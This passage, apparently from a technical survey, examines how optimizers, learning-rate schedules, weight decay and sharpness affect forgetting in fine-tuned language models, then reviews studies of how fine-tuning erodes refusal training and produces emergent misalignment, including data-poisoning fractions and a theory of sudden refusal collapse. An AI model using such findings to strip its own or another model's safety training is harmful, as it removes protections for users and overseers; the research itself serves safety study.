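The results for different LoRA ranks are harder to explain. On mathematics, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks but got worse at high ranks, where LoRA is less restrictive. When Qu and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, Muon caused more forgetting than Adam at the lowest ranks. The gap almost vanished at ranks of 32 to 64, then widened again at higher ranks. For a linear model, they prove that the worst-case harm from a mismatch has an upper bound that grows with the rank and is zero at rank one. The large gap in forgetting at the lowest ranks doesn't fit this result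 well, although a fixed learning rate may not suit every rank equally.

Their linear theory also doesn't explain why using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning should help. Suppose the two-weight model, after learning its original example with input (2, 1), must learn a new answer for the input (1, 2). If its prediction there is too low by *r*, gradient descent corrects it by adding *r*(1, 2)/5 to the weights, and sign descent by adding *r*(1, 1)/3. Gradient descent then changes the old prediction by 0.8*r* and sign descent changes it by *r*, so gradient descent disturbs the old prediction less for the same correction, whichever optimizer was used for pretraining. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no theory of how the mismatch disrupts pretrained knowledge.

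### Muon-based fine-tuning of AdamW models

In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) combined Muon with several forms of SAM. They fine-tuned nanoGPT (a GPT-2-small model with 124 million parameters) and Pythia-70M on code, mathematics, text about music and chat instructions. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on educational web text and compared optimizers at the same fine-tuning loss, using three seeds.

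The Muon-based methods raised the loss on the old task about 1.6 times as much as AdamW did on nanoGPT, and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. The fine-tuning loss was equal, so this extra forgetting can't be a side effect of learning the new task better.

Geetika and colleagues state that all runs started from the same model, pretrained with AdamW, and attribute part of the gap to optimizer mismatch. But their description of the experiment is inconsistent. They introduce it as a comparison of models pretrained with different optimizers, and they exclude SGD because its runs started from a clearly higher loss, which couldn't happen if every run started from the same model.

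They may have used the models from their main experiment, in which each optimizer had trained the public nanoGPT and Pythia weights on nearly 400 million more tokens. The ratios would then combine the effects of that extra training with those of fine-tuning. Either way, none of the models had been trained with Muon from the start of pretraining, so the figures support the claim that AdamW suits AdamW-pretrained models but can't show whether Muon suits Muon-pretrained ones.

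Li and colleagues tested both kinds of model on a much larger scale, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They used models with 30 million to 600 million parameters and swept the learning rate on four fine-tuning datasets. AdamW was consistently better than Muon for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, but neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon-pretrained models.

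| Study | Better on Adam- or AdamW-pretrained models | Better on Muon-pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimizer-Model Consistency* | AdamW | Muon |
| Qu and colleagues | Adam | Muon |
| Geetika and colleagues | AdamW | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | AdamW | Neither consistently |

The evidence is therefore much stronger for AdamW-pretrained models, and anyone fully fine-tuning one has good reason to use AdamW. The two studies that favour Muon for Muon-pretrained models each used a single pretrained model, while Li and colleagues varied model size and the amount of pretraining data. Muon's advantage in fine-tuning these models may depend on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

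### How Muon loses its lead

Fine-tuning each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it allows a comparison of AdamW and Muon over the whole of training. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, the model pretrained with Muon already had a lower loss on web text and on all three fine-tuning datasets before fine-tuning, as the table shows. The table's last column describes the frontiers after fine-tuning.

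| Text | AdamW, before | Muon, before | Muon's position after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.010 | 2.974 | – |
| Alpaca | 3.483 | 3.235 | Clearly better |
| Magicoder | 3.264 | 3.000 | Slightly better |
| MetaMathQA | 3.510 | 3.200 | Slightly worse |

On mathematics, Muon started with its largest lead, 0.31, but ended slightly behind. The researchers suspect the cause is a tendency to memorize, which they inferred from the shuffled-text experiment and expect to hurt most on reasoning tasks.

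They also argue that memorizing does the most harm when data are scarce, but MetaMathQA was the largest of the three datasets. Fine-tuning made about two passes over each dataset, which took 800 steps on Alpaca, 1,800 on Magicoder and 6,100 on MetaMathQA. Muon's final position got worse in the same order. A simpler explanation is that the head start mattered less as fine-tuning got longer. That would explain why the lead shrank, but not why Muon ended up behind.

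The researchers describe the result as a dilemma. On their evidence, fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model with Muon limits forgetting but may weaken the model's gains in reasoning. They conclude that Muon needs a better fine-tuning method.

Switching a Muon-pretrained model to AdamW for fine-tuning may not make it match an AdamW-pretrained model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Muon-pretrained models with both optimizers and used the better result for each model. AdamW-pretrained models still balanced learning and forgetting better once pretraining had used enough data. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers therefore can't explain the result, and the cause probably lies in the pretrained weights.

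## Sharpness, training length and forgetting

A pretrained model's sharpness, meaning how fast its loss rises when its weights change slightly, could explain why some models forget more than others. The learning rate, its schedule, the length of pretraining and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) all affect sharpness, so developers can adjust it without changing the data or the architecture.

### Why sharpness should predict forgetting

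Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the same second-order expansion as the theory of optimizer mismatch. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and *H* is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, then

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta), \qquad \kappa(\Delta)=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

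Here κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the update. A fine-tuning step of length 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.05 if the curvature is 10, and by 0.5 if it is 100.

Some researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of *H*, the highest curvature in any direction, and others by the trace, the total over all directions. Suppose a model has ten weights, with a curvature of 100 along one and 1 along each of the others. The largest eigenvalue is 100 and the trace is 109, but the curvature along an update that leaves the first weight unchanged is only 1. During pretraining, developers rarely know which way later fine-tuning will move the weights, so they can only lower sharpness in general and hope that this lowers the curvature in those directions.

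### The rescaling objection

A standard objection, which Watts and colleagues credit to Dinh and colleagues (2017), is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, and its loss is ½(*uv* − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have zero loss. At zero loss, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is *u*² + *v*², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). In ordinary networks, one can often multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the function.

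This is a serious problem for using sharpness to judge how well a function generalizes. It is less serious for forgetting, because fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Adding 0.1 to *v* raises the loss by 0.005 at (1, 1) and by 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so the sharper version is more fragile to a weight change of a given size.

Researchers can also test models with changes proportional to the weights. If both weights grow by 10%, the product becomes 1.21 in either case. Watts and colleagues scaled their random noise to the size of each weight matrix, and 4-bit quantization also adjusts to the size of the numbers it rounds. Rescaling whole layers therefore can't explain their noise or quantization results. Finally, weight decay favours balanced weights. Among all solutions with *uv* = 1, (1, 1) has both the smallest sum of squares and the lowest sharpness.

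### How the learning rate limits sharpness

On a loss with curvature *h*, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*h*. If *h* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 (as described by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*) that sharpness, the loss's largest curvature, tends to rise during gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η, then oscillates around that value. A learning rate of 0.01 would cap sharpness at about 200, and a rate of 0.001 would cap it at about 2,000.

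Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that the same rule holds for language models, which train on noisy batches with adaptive optimizers. But they cite several studies in which lowering the learning rate during pretraining moved models into sharper regions. The usual drop in the learning rate late in pretraining may therefore lower the loss but make the model sharper.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

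Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a model can keep improving during pretraining while its fine-tuned versions get worse, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B and two 7-billion-parameter models, choosing for each checkpoint the learning rate that worked best on the new task.

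The clearest case of harm from longer pretraining was OLMo-1B after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its image score but also made it lose more of its earlier abilities.

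The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 for the smaller model when its decline began. The larger models might be immune, or they might not have trained for long enough.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confound. To remove it, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the models' weights, the loss rose more in models that had trained longer. At some point, this larger rise outweighed the base model's improvement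 from longer training.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best rate for each model helped in some cases, because smaller steps can offset a model's sensitivity if they are still enough to learn the task. But even with the best rate, the loss on the original web text eventually rose for four of the six datasets in the main comparison, and performance on the new task eventually got worse for two.

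Their theory uses the two-layer linear network from the discussion of simplicity bias, which learns strong directions before weak ones. With *d* dimensions and noise of variance γ² on every weight, learning a direction of strength σ changes the expected loss after noise by about

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma.$$

Suppose *d* = 100 and γ = 0.1, so that 2*d*γ² = 2. Learning a direction of strength 4 lowers the noisy loss by 8, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1, because the added sensitivity to noise outweighs the gain in accuracy. Late in pretraining, the model mostly learns weak directions, so further training eventually raises the noisy loss.

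They also prove that overtraining is inevitable in this network if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing restrains fine-tuning. The proof relies on the fact that, in this model, a direction that pretraining has not learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot damage it. This may not be true of real networks.

### Training length or learning-rate decay

Rofin and colleagues instead attribute overtraining to learning-rate decay, which makes the base model sharper and so more prone to forgetting. The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues don't rule this out. All of those runs ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer schedules also include more steps at low rates, so longer training could increase forgetting through decay.

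The learning rate in fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, at a range of constant learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model.

This is because larger steps lower the loss less per unit of rotation. In the first 100 steps, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. For example, if a step of size *s* rotates the representation by *s* and lowers the loss by *s* − *s*²/2, then one step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 for a rotation of 1, while a step of size 0.5 lowers it by 0.375 for a rotation of 0.5. The representation of a model trained with large steps therefore has to rotate further to reach the same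 loss.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested learning rate decay directly. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, either keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up or lowering it on one of several common schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on instructions, searching separately for its best learning rate. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule for each measure. The last column gives the average score on tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness.

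| Model | Pretraining loss | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |

Removing learning rate decay made every base model worse and every fine-tuned model better. The gains are small, and one of 0.3 points could easily be chance. However, the pattern recurred when Yano and colleagues added mid-training, an intermediate stage on higher-quality data. At 8 billion parameters, the model whose rate decayed only in mid-training was the best before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it scored 2.5 points lower than the model whose rate never decayed.

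Decay also made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times sharper, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. Across schedules, the correlation between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71. With only seven schedules, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. At a high learning rate, a model's loss fluctuates above the lowest value nearby, and lowering the rate lets the model get closer to that value. If fine-tuning uses smaller steps than pretraining did, a model pretrained without learning-rate decay can do this during fine-tuning, so some of its disadvantage in pretraining loss was temporary.

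### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues ran the most extensive test of whether lower sharpness reduces forgetting, with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. Their models had 20, 60 or 150 million parameters and trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They tried three changes to the usual AdamW recipe: adding SAM, raising the peak learning rate, and shortening the final period in which the learning rate falls. They then fine-tuned the models on code, two mathematics datasets, instructions and text about music, and compared the best trade-offs each recipe achieved between loss on the new task and loss on the old data.

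SAM had a better frontier than AdamW on all five datasets. The largest reported effect was in the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on the programming dataset StarCoder to the same loss, the old loss had risen by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, or 80% less forgetting with SAM. The gap was smallest on the instruction dataset, probably because it is closest to the pretraining text.

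SAM often had a slightly higher pretraining loss than AdamW at the same number of tokens, so it might have reduced forgetting only by having the same effect as a shorter training run. Watts and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints at the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three datasets, AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss approached 3.43, while SAM models kept improving. The comparison is unusually good evidence because it holds both pretraining loss and fine-tuning loss fixed.

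Changing the learning rate also reduced forgetting. Forgetting kept falling as the peak rate rose, even at 0.003, ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Forgetting was lowest when the decay period was 5% of training, the shortest tested, whereas a 20% decay period gave the lowest pretraining loss.

Given these results, some of the extra forgetting at larger token budgets may come from a lower learning rate rather than from the additional tokens. Watts and colleagues tuned AdamW's peak learning rate for each budget, and for the 60-million-parameter model it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. They used the same rates for SAM, so this doesn't affect its comparison with AdamW.

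In models trained on many tokens, 4-bit quantization raised loss a third to a half as much with SAM as with AdamW. At 24 billion tokens, loss rose by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay also reduced the increase.

Using SAM only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% more computation instead of about 100%. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The AdamW model averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM model 42.9. When both were then fine-tuned to the same loss, the SAM model forgot 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with the other and 35% less with the instruction dataset. The paper is inconsistent about the music dataset, with less forgetting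 reported in the results section but no improvement in the conclusion.

After 4-bit quantization, the average benchmark score fell to 38.9 with AdamW and 40.6 with SAM, which the paper describes as 40% less degradation. But about four-fifths of SAM's lead came from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where AdamW's score dropped from 44.0 to 21.6 and SAM's from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, both measured from AdamW's scores before quantization.

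Watts and colleagues tested whether curvature explains these results by measuring it along the fine-tuning updates. Curvature rose with the number of pretraining tokens, though more slowly with SAM, and fell as the peak learning rate increased. The quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, and it was least accurate for AdamW models with large token budgets, where forgetting was worst. Curvature therefore seems more reliable for ranking models by how much they forget than for estimating the amount.

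### Weight decay and plasticity

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it keeps its old abilities. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay (λ, usually 0.1 by default), then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table shows which λ gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

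| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longest run, the pretraining loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with λ = 0.3 and 2.706 with λ = 1.0. Both models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the λ = 0.1 model, even though the λ = 1.0 model's pretraining loss was about 0.1 higher, which is a large gap. A λ of 10 was too strong and substantially damaged pretraining.

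Han and colleagues suggest several reasons. With stronger decay, a linear classifier could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's representations, so fine-tuning may have had less left to learn. The models also overfitted their pretraining data less, and the product of their query and key matrices had a lower rank, by about half at λ = 1.0 in OLMo-2. These are correlations, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the three changes.

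The study measured only learning, so it doesn't show whether these models also forget less. A model that learns better doesn't necessarily forget less. Rofin and colleagues describe sharp, overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. Yano and colleagues instead describe flat models as more adaptable, but their scores after fine-tuning include tests of knowledge from pretraining, so a model could score well by forgetting less.

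### When the worse base model wins

The curvature formula gives a simple condition for when a worse base model ends up with the lower loss on old data. If model A starts with the lower loss but has the higher curvature, and fine-tuning moves both models equally far, model B overtakes it when

$$\|\Delta\|^2 > \frac{2\,(L_B-L_A)}{\kappa_A-\kappa_B}.$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 100, while model B has a loss of 3.07 and a curvature of 40. B has the lower loss once fine-tuning moves the weights by more than about 0.048. After a change of length 0.02, A's loss is 3.02 and B's is 3.08. After a change of length 0.1, A's loss is 3.50 and B's is 3.27.

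A flatter but weaker base model should therefore be a good choice when the new task differs a lot from pretraining or fine-tuning uses a high learning rate, but a poor one when fine-tuning is light. The experiments fit this fairly well. SAM helped least on the dataset closest to the pretraining text, and Springer and colleagues found that larger changes to the weights made overtraining appear at smaller token budgets. The condition doesn't include how well a model learns the new task, so it doesn't apply to the results on weight decay. Han and colleagues add that for very large models, or very long runs, a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

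### Shampoo, forgetting and effective rank

Pascanu and colleagues studied forgetting through the geometry of representations rather than sharpness. In their small Shampoo experiments, they trained a network with one hidden layer on three handwritten-digit recognition tasks in a row, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They used SGD, AdamW or Shampoo from the same starting weights, and stopped training on each task when test error was lowest. Over ten seeds, the Shampoo networks ended with the highest average accuracy across all three tasks, and their representations had a lower effective rank.

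In the other experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass over each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to how SGD updates weights. It adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so the combined step overshoots and later steps have to correct it. They argue that this wasted movement spreads the representation over more directions than the task needs. Shampoo accounts for how weights interact, so it should use fewer directions and leave more free for later tasks.

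This seems to conflict with the results for Muon. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon gave representations a higher effective rank than Adam did, and took this to be why they transfer better. But Shampoo without its running sums makes the same update as Muon, so we would expect the two optimizers to change the rank in the same direction.

Part of the answer may be that transfer benefits from a representation that already contains many features, while an old task is preserved if training on the new one leaves its features unchanged. Forgetting then depends on how much the two tasks overlap, which rank affects only indirectly. If two tasks each use 10 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, on average 10% of the squared length of a direction from one task lies in the space spanned by the other's directions. With 50 directions each, the figure is 50%. But if both tasks use the same 10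 directions, they overlap completely despite the low rank.

The experiment with pairs of digits supports this reading. The network trained with Adam forgot more than the one trained with Shampoo, and its features for different digits pointed in more similar directions. Having similar features for different classes was therefore associated with more forgetting, even though a low rank was associated with less forgetting in the shuffled-pixel experiment.

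Shampoo's running sums could also protect the directions that earlier tasks used most, if they carry over from one task to the next. Muon has no comparable long-term record. Shampoo may also have needed fewer steps to reach its lowest test error, and a shorter run would disturb earlier tasks less. Testing these explanations would require training networks with Shampoo and Muon on the same sequence of tasks, with and without the running sums, and measuring the rank and the overlap at matched loss.

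## Whether safety-relevant behaviour varies with training settings

After pretraining, developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, just as it can weaken other abilities the model learned earlier. The results on forgetting therefore suggest that the learning rate, the training length and perhaps the optimizer affect how safely a model behaves. The experiments below measure this behaviour directly, but none of those on language models compares optimizers.

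### Refusal, emergent misalignment and deception

To measure refusal, researchers send a model harmful requests and have a second model, the judge, decide which answers are unsafe. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so some researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests (such as how to kill a process on a computer) that the model refuses.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with two scores from 0 to 100. The "aligned" score rates how well an answer fits human values, and the "harmless" score falls only if the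 answer contains something harmful. Gibberish can therefore get a low "aligned" score but a high "harmless" score. On 200 ordinary user questions, their fine-tuned models averaged 34 for "aligned" and 68 for "harmless".

A learning rate that is far too high can leave a model unable to write sensible answers. Such a model may produce few harmful answers even if it has lost its safety training, which matters when comparing training settings.

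A model deceives when it leads someone to believe something that it treats as false. A wrong answer isn't enough to show deception, because the model may not have learned the right answer. A test has to compare the model's answers when it has a reason to mislead and when it doesn't. None of the experiments below makes that comparison, so they don't show whether training settings affect deception.

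### Inferring refusals from forgetting

Watts and colleagues found that pretraining with SAM reduced forgetting at equal loss on the new task, and several studies found that AdamW suits AdamW-pretrained models better than Muon does. These studies measured loss on web text or scores on general benchmarks, so they do not show whether the same choices protect refusals.

The average loss over web text can hide a large change in refusals. If harmful requests made up 0.1% of the test text, and the loss on the correct refusals rose from 0.1 to 5, the average loss would rise by only about 0.005. Refusals also come from later training, so the loss on them has its own curvature, and a model can be in a flat region of the pretraining loss but a sharp region of the refusal loss.

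Robustness to blurred images is an even weaker guide to safety-relevant behaviour. A classifier that recognizes blurred photographs has learned to ignore accidental damage, but to resist a disguised harmful request, a model has to recognize what the request is for.

### Learning rate, batch size and refusals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tested how the learning rate affects three methods for protecting refusals during fine-tuning. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training data, and BEA trains the model to respond safely to a hidden trigger. AsFT, their own method, restricts the direction in which the weights can move. It takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its untrained base model as the "alignment direction", and adds a penalty to the loss:

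$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C^{\perp}\Delta W\|^2.$$

Here Δ*W* is the change in the weights, *C*^⊥ keeps the part of that change perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The defences SafeInstr and BEA kept harmful answers rare only within a narrow range of learning rates, and outside it harmful answers increased quickly. AsFT worked over a wider range. Comparing defences at a single learning rate could therefore make one look useless when it only needs a different rate. The effect of SafeInstr and BEA also depended on the task. In the main experiments, which all used a learning rate of 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task led to 48.0% unsafe answers, which SafeInstr cut to 9.2% and BEA to 7.2%. On a news-classification task, ordinary fine-tuning led to 17.6% unsafe answers, which SafeInstr lowered only to 16.8% and BEA to 16.4%.

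The test doesn't hold task loss equal across learning rates, so a model with few harmful answers may simply have learned less. The main experiments come closer to a fair comparison. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which 100 were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning and AsFT both reached 84.3% accuracy on the news task, but 17.6% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after AsFT. However, news accuracy doesn't measure how well each model learned the harmful examples, and AsFT may have worked by preventing the model from learning them.

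The penalty may also depend less on direction than it appears to. Yang and colleagues found that the models stayed safe when the weights moved 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost any update is nearly perpendicular to a given direction. If the alignment direction is a single vector, the penalty is close to a penalty on the size of the whole update. That alone would make the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Comparing AsFT with a penalty on the total distance the weights move would test this.

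A larger sweep concerns the opposite process, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it to choose settings for later experiments in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They fine-tuned all its weights with AdamW on 1,200 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using every combination of six learning rates, six batch sizes and one to three epochs, which produced 108 models.

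Training for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001 with batches of eight gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These were the lowest learning rate and the smallest batch size in the sweep, so a lower rate might have done better. Li and colleagues measured over-refusal in only 60 of the 108 models, leaving out the two highest learning rates. They describe the balance as consistently good across those 60, which suggests that the settings mattered little within that range.

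An answer counted as a refusal if it began with one of a fixed list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick, but it also counts helpful answers that open with an apology as refusals.

The sweep can't show whether batch size or learning rate matters at equal task loss, because some models must have learned far more from the refusals than others. The runs ranged from about 5 steps to 450, and the highest learning rate was 50 times the lowest. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far AdamW can move the weights, therefore varied by a factor of about 4,500.

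### Why refusals might collapse suddenly

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can also weaken refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026; not the Springer who studied overtraining) offers a geometric explanation. It starts from evidence that refusals depend on relatively few directions in the space of weights. In one study it cites, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety training, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

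An unrelated task should hardly touch those directions. If 1,000 directions out of a billion affect refusals, a random update has on average only a millionth of its squared length in them. But Springer and colleagues argue that the path of fine-tuning can bend towards these directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them. For gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg,$$

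where *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, *H* is that loss's Hessian, and *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The first term may miss the sensitive directions entirely. If the second term doesn't, the weights move into them by a distance proportional to *t*². The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with *t*⁴.

A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Suppose that the new task's loss is −*x* + *xy* and that the loss on refusals rises by 50*y*². The first step changes only *x*, which is harmless. But the gradient for *y* equals *x*, so as *x* grows, training pushes *y* further from zero. The loss on refusals rises by about 0.0013 by *t* = 0.1, 0.020 by *t* = 0.2 and 0.33 by *t* = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the increase by about 16, so refusals could appear to collapse suddenly.

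In this theory, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps changes nothing. Every run on the same task follows the same path, so two runs that reach the same task loss have done the same damage to refusals. At equal task loss, the learning rate can change that damage only through effects the theory leaves out, such as large steps and noisy batches. Adam and Muon would follow different paths from gradient descent, and the theory doesn't show which path is safer.

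The printed proof of the *t*⁴ law has a gap. It approximates the damage with a quadratic formula whose error can be as large as a multiple of *t*³. When *t* is small, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴, so the error could cancel the damage the proof is supposed to guarantee. The two-weight example doesn't have this problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. The bending path is a plausible mechanism, but the proof doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable. The experiments don't test the law either, because they compare datasets rather than training lengths.

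### Emergent misalignment at nearly equal loss

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or it could become harmful in general. Both solutions might fit the training data about equally well, so emergent misalignment is a question about implicit bias. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one.

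Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead to a less harmful solution. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some runs lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others repeatedly raised and lowered the rate in one of three patterns.

They then looked for exceptions to the rule that models which fit the bad advice better behave worse. An exception is a pair of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also has the better safety score. The table gives the largest gap in score among these pairs, and the correlation between training loss and score across runs. A positive correlation means that models with higher training loss tended to behave better.

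| Test questions | Largest gap, "aligned" | Largest gap, "harmless" | Correlation, "aligned" | Correlation, "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 harmful requests | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 200 ordinary questions | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 24 standard questions for emergent misalignment | 16.1 | 17.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On the two large sets of questions, no run beat another by more than about four points while also fitting the training data better. This is the most direct evidence here about behaviour at matched loss, and it suggests that the schedule affected behaviour mainly by changing how much of the bad advice the model learned. In most of the other combinations of model and dataset, misalignment also increased as the training loss fell.

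Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gaps on the 24 standard questions to the small number of questions. But each model answered each question 100 times, so random variation between answers should give a model's average a standard error of at most about one point, which is too small to explain a gap of 16 points. Different schedules may therefore change which questions get harmful answers, even when the average over a broad set hardly changes.

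The experiment covers a narrow range of training procedures. The loss curves for different schedules were often very similar or eventually converged, so the runs may all have reached much the same solution. Zhang and colleagues accept this possibility, but say the runs may instead have reached different solutions that were all broadly misaligned. They suggest studying sharpness next. SAM or a different optimizer might change the result more than a different schedule does.

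### The starting model and the data

The misaligned models retained some traces of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared these models' "harmless" scores on each question with those of the pretrained model, which had never had safety training. The average correlation was about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The original models' activations on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. How likely a question is to get a harmful answer therefore depends partly on the starting model.

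Fine-tuning also shifted the models' representations of the test questions, in much the same directions as those of the training questions. In a middle layer, the more a test question's activations before fine-tuning overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similar the shift was. This overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions accounted for only 26%.

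Changing the data had large effects. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the share of unsafe answers was 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean news data and 46.8% when 20% of the examples were harmful. Openly harmful content isn't necessary to cause broad misalignment, since Zhang and colleagues found some even after training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more.

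Li and colleagues varied the data and the starting model but kept the training settings fixed. They trained on 2,400 examples, which were either harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were unsafe and the average percentage of harmless requests that were refused.

| Starting model | Training requests | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
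|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 2.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless but suspicious | 27.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Both | 9.7 | 15.9 |

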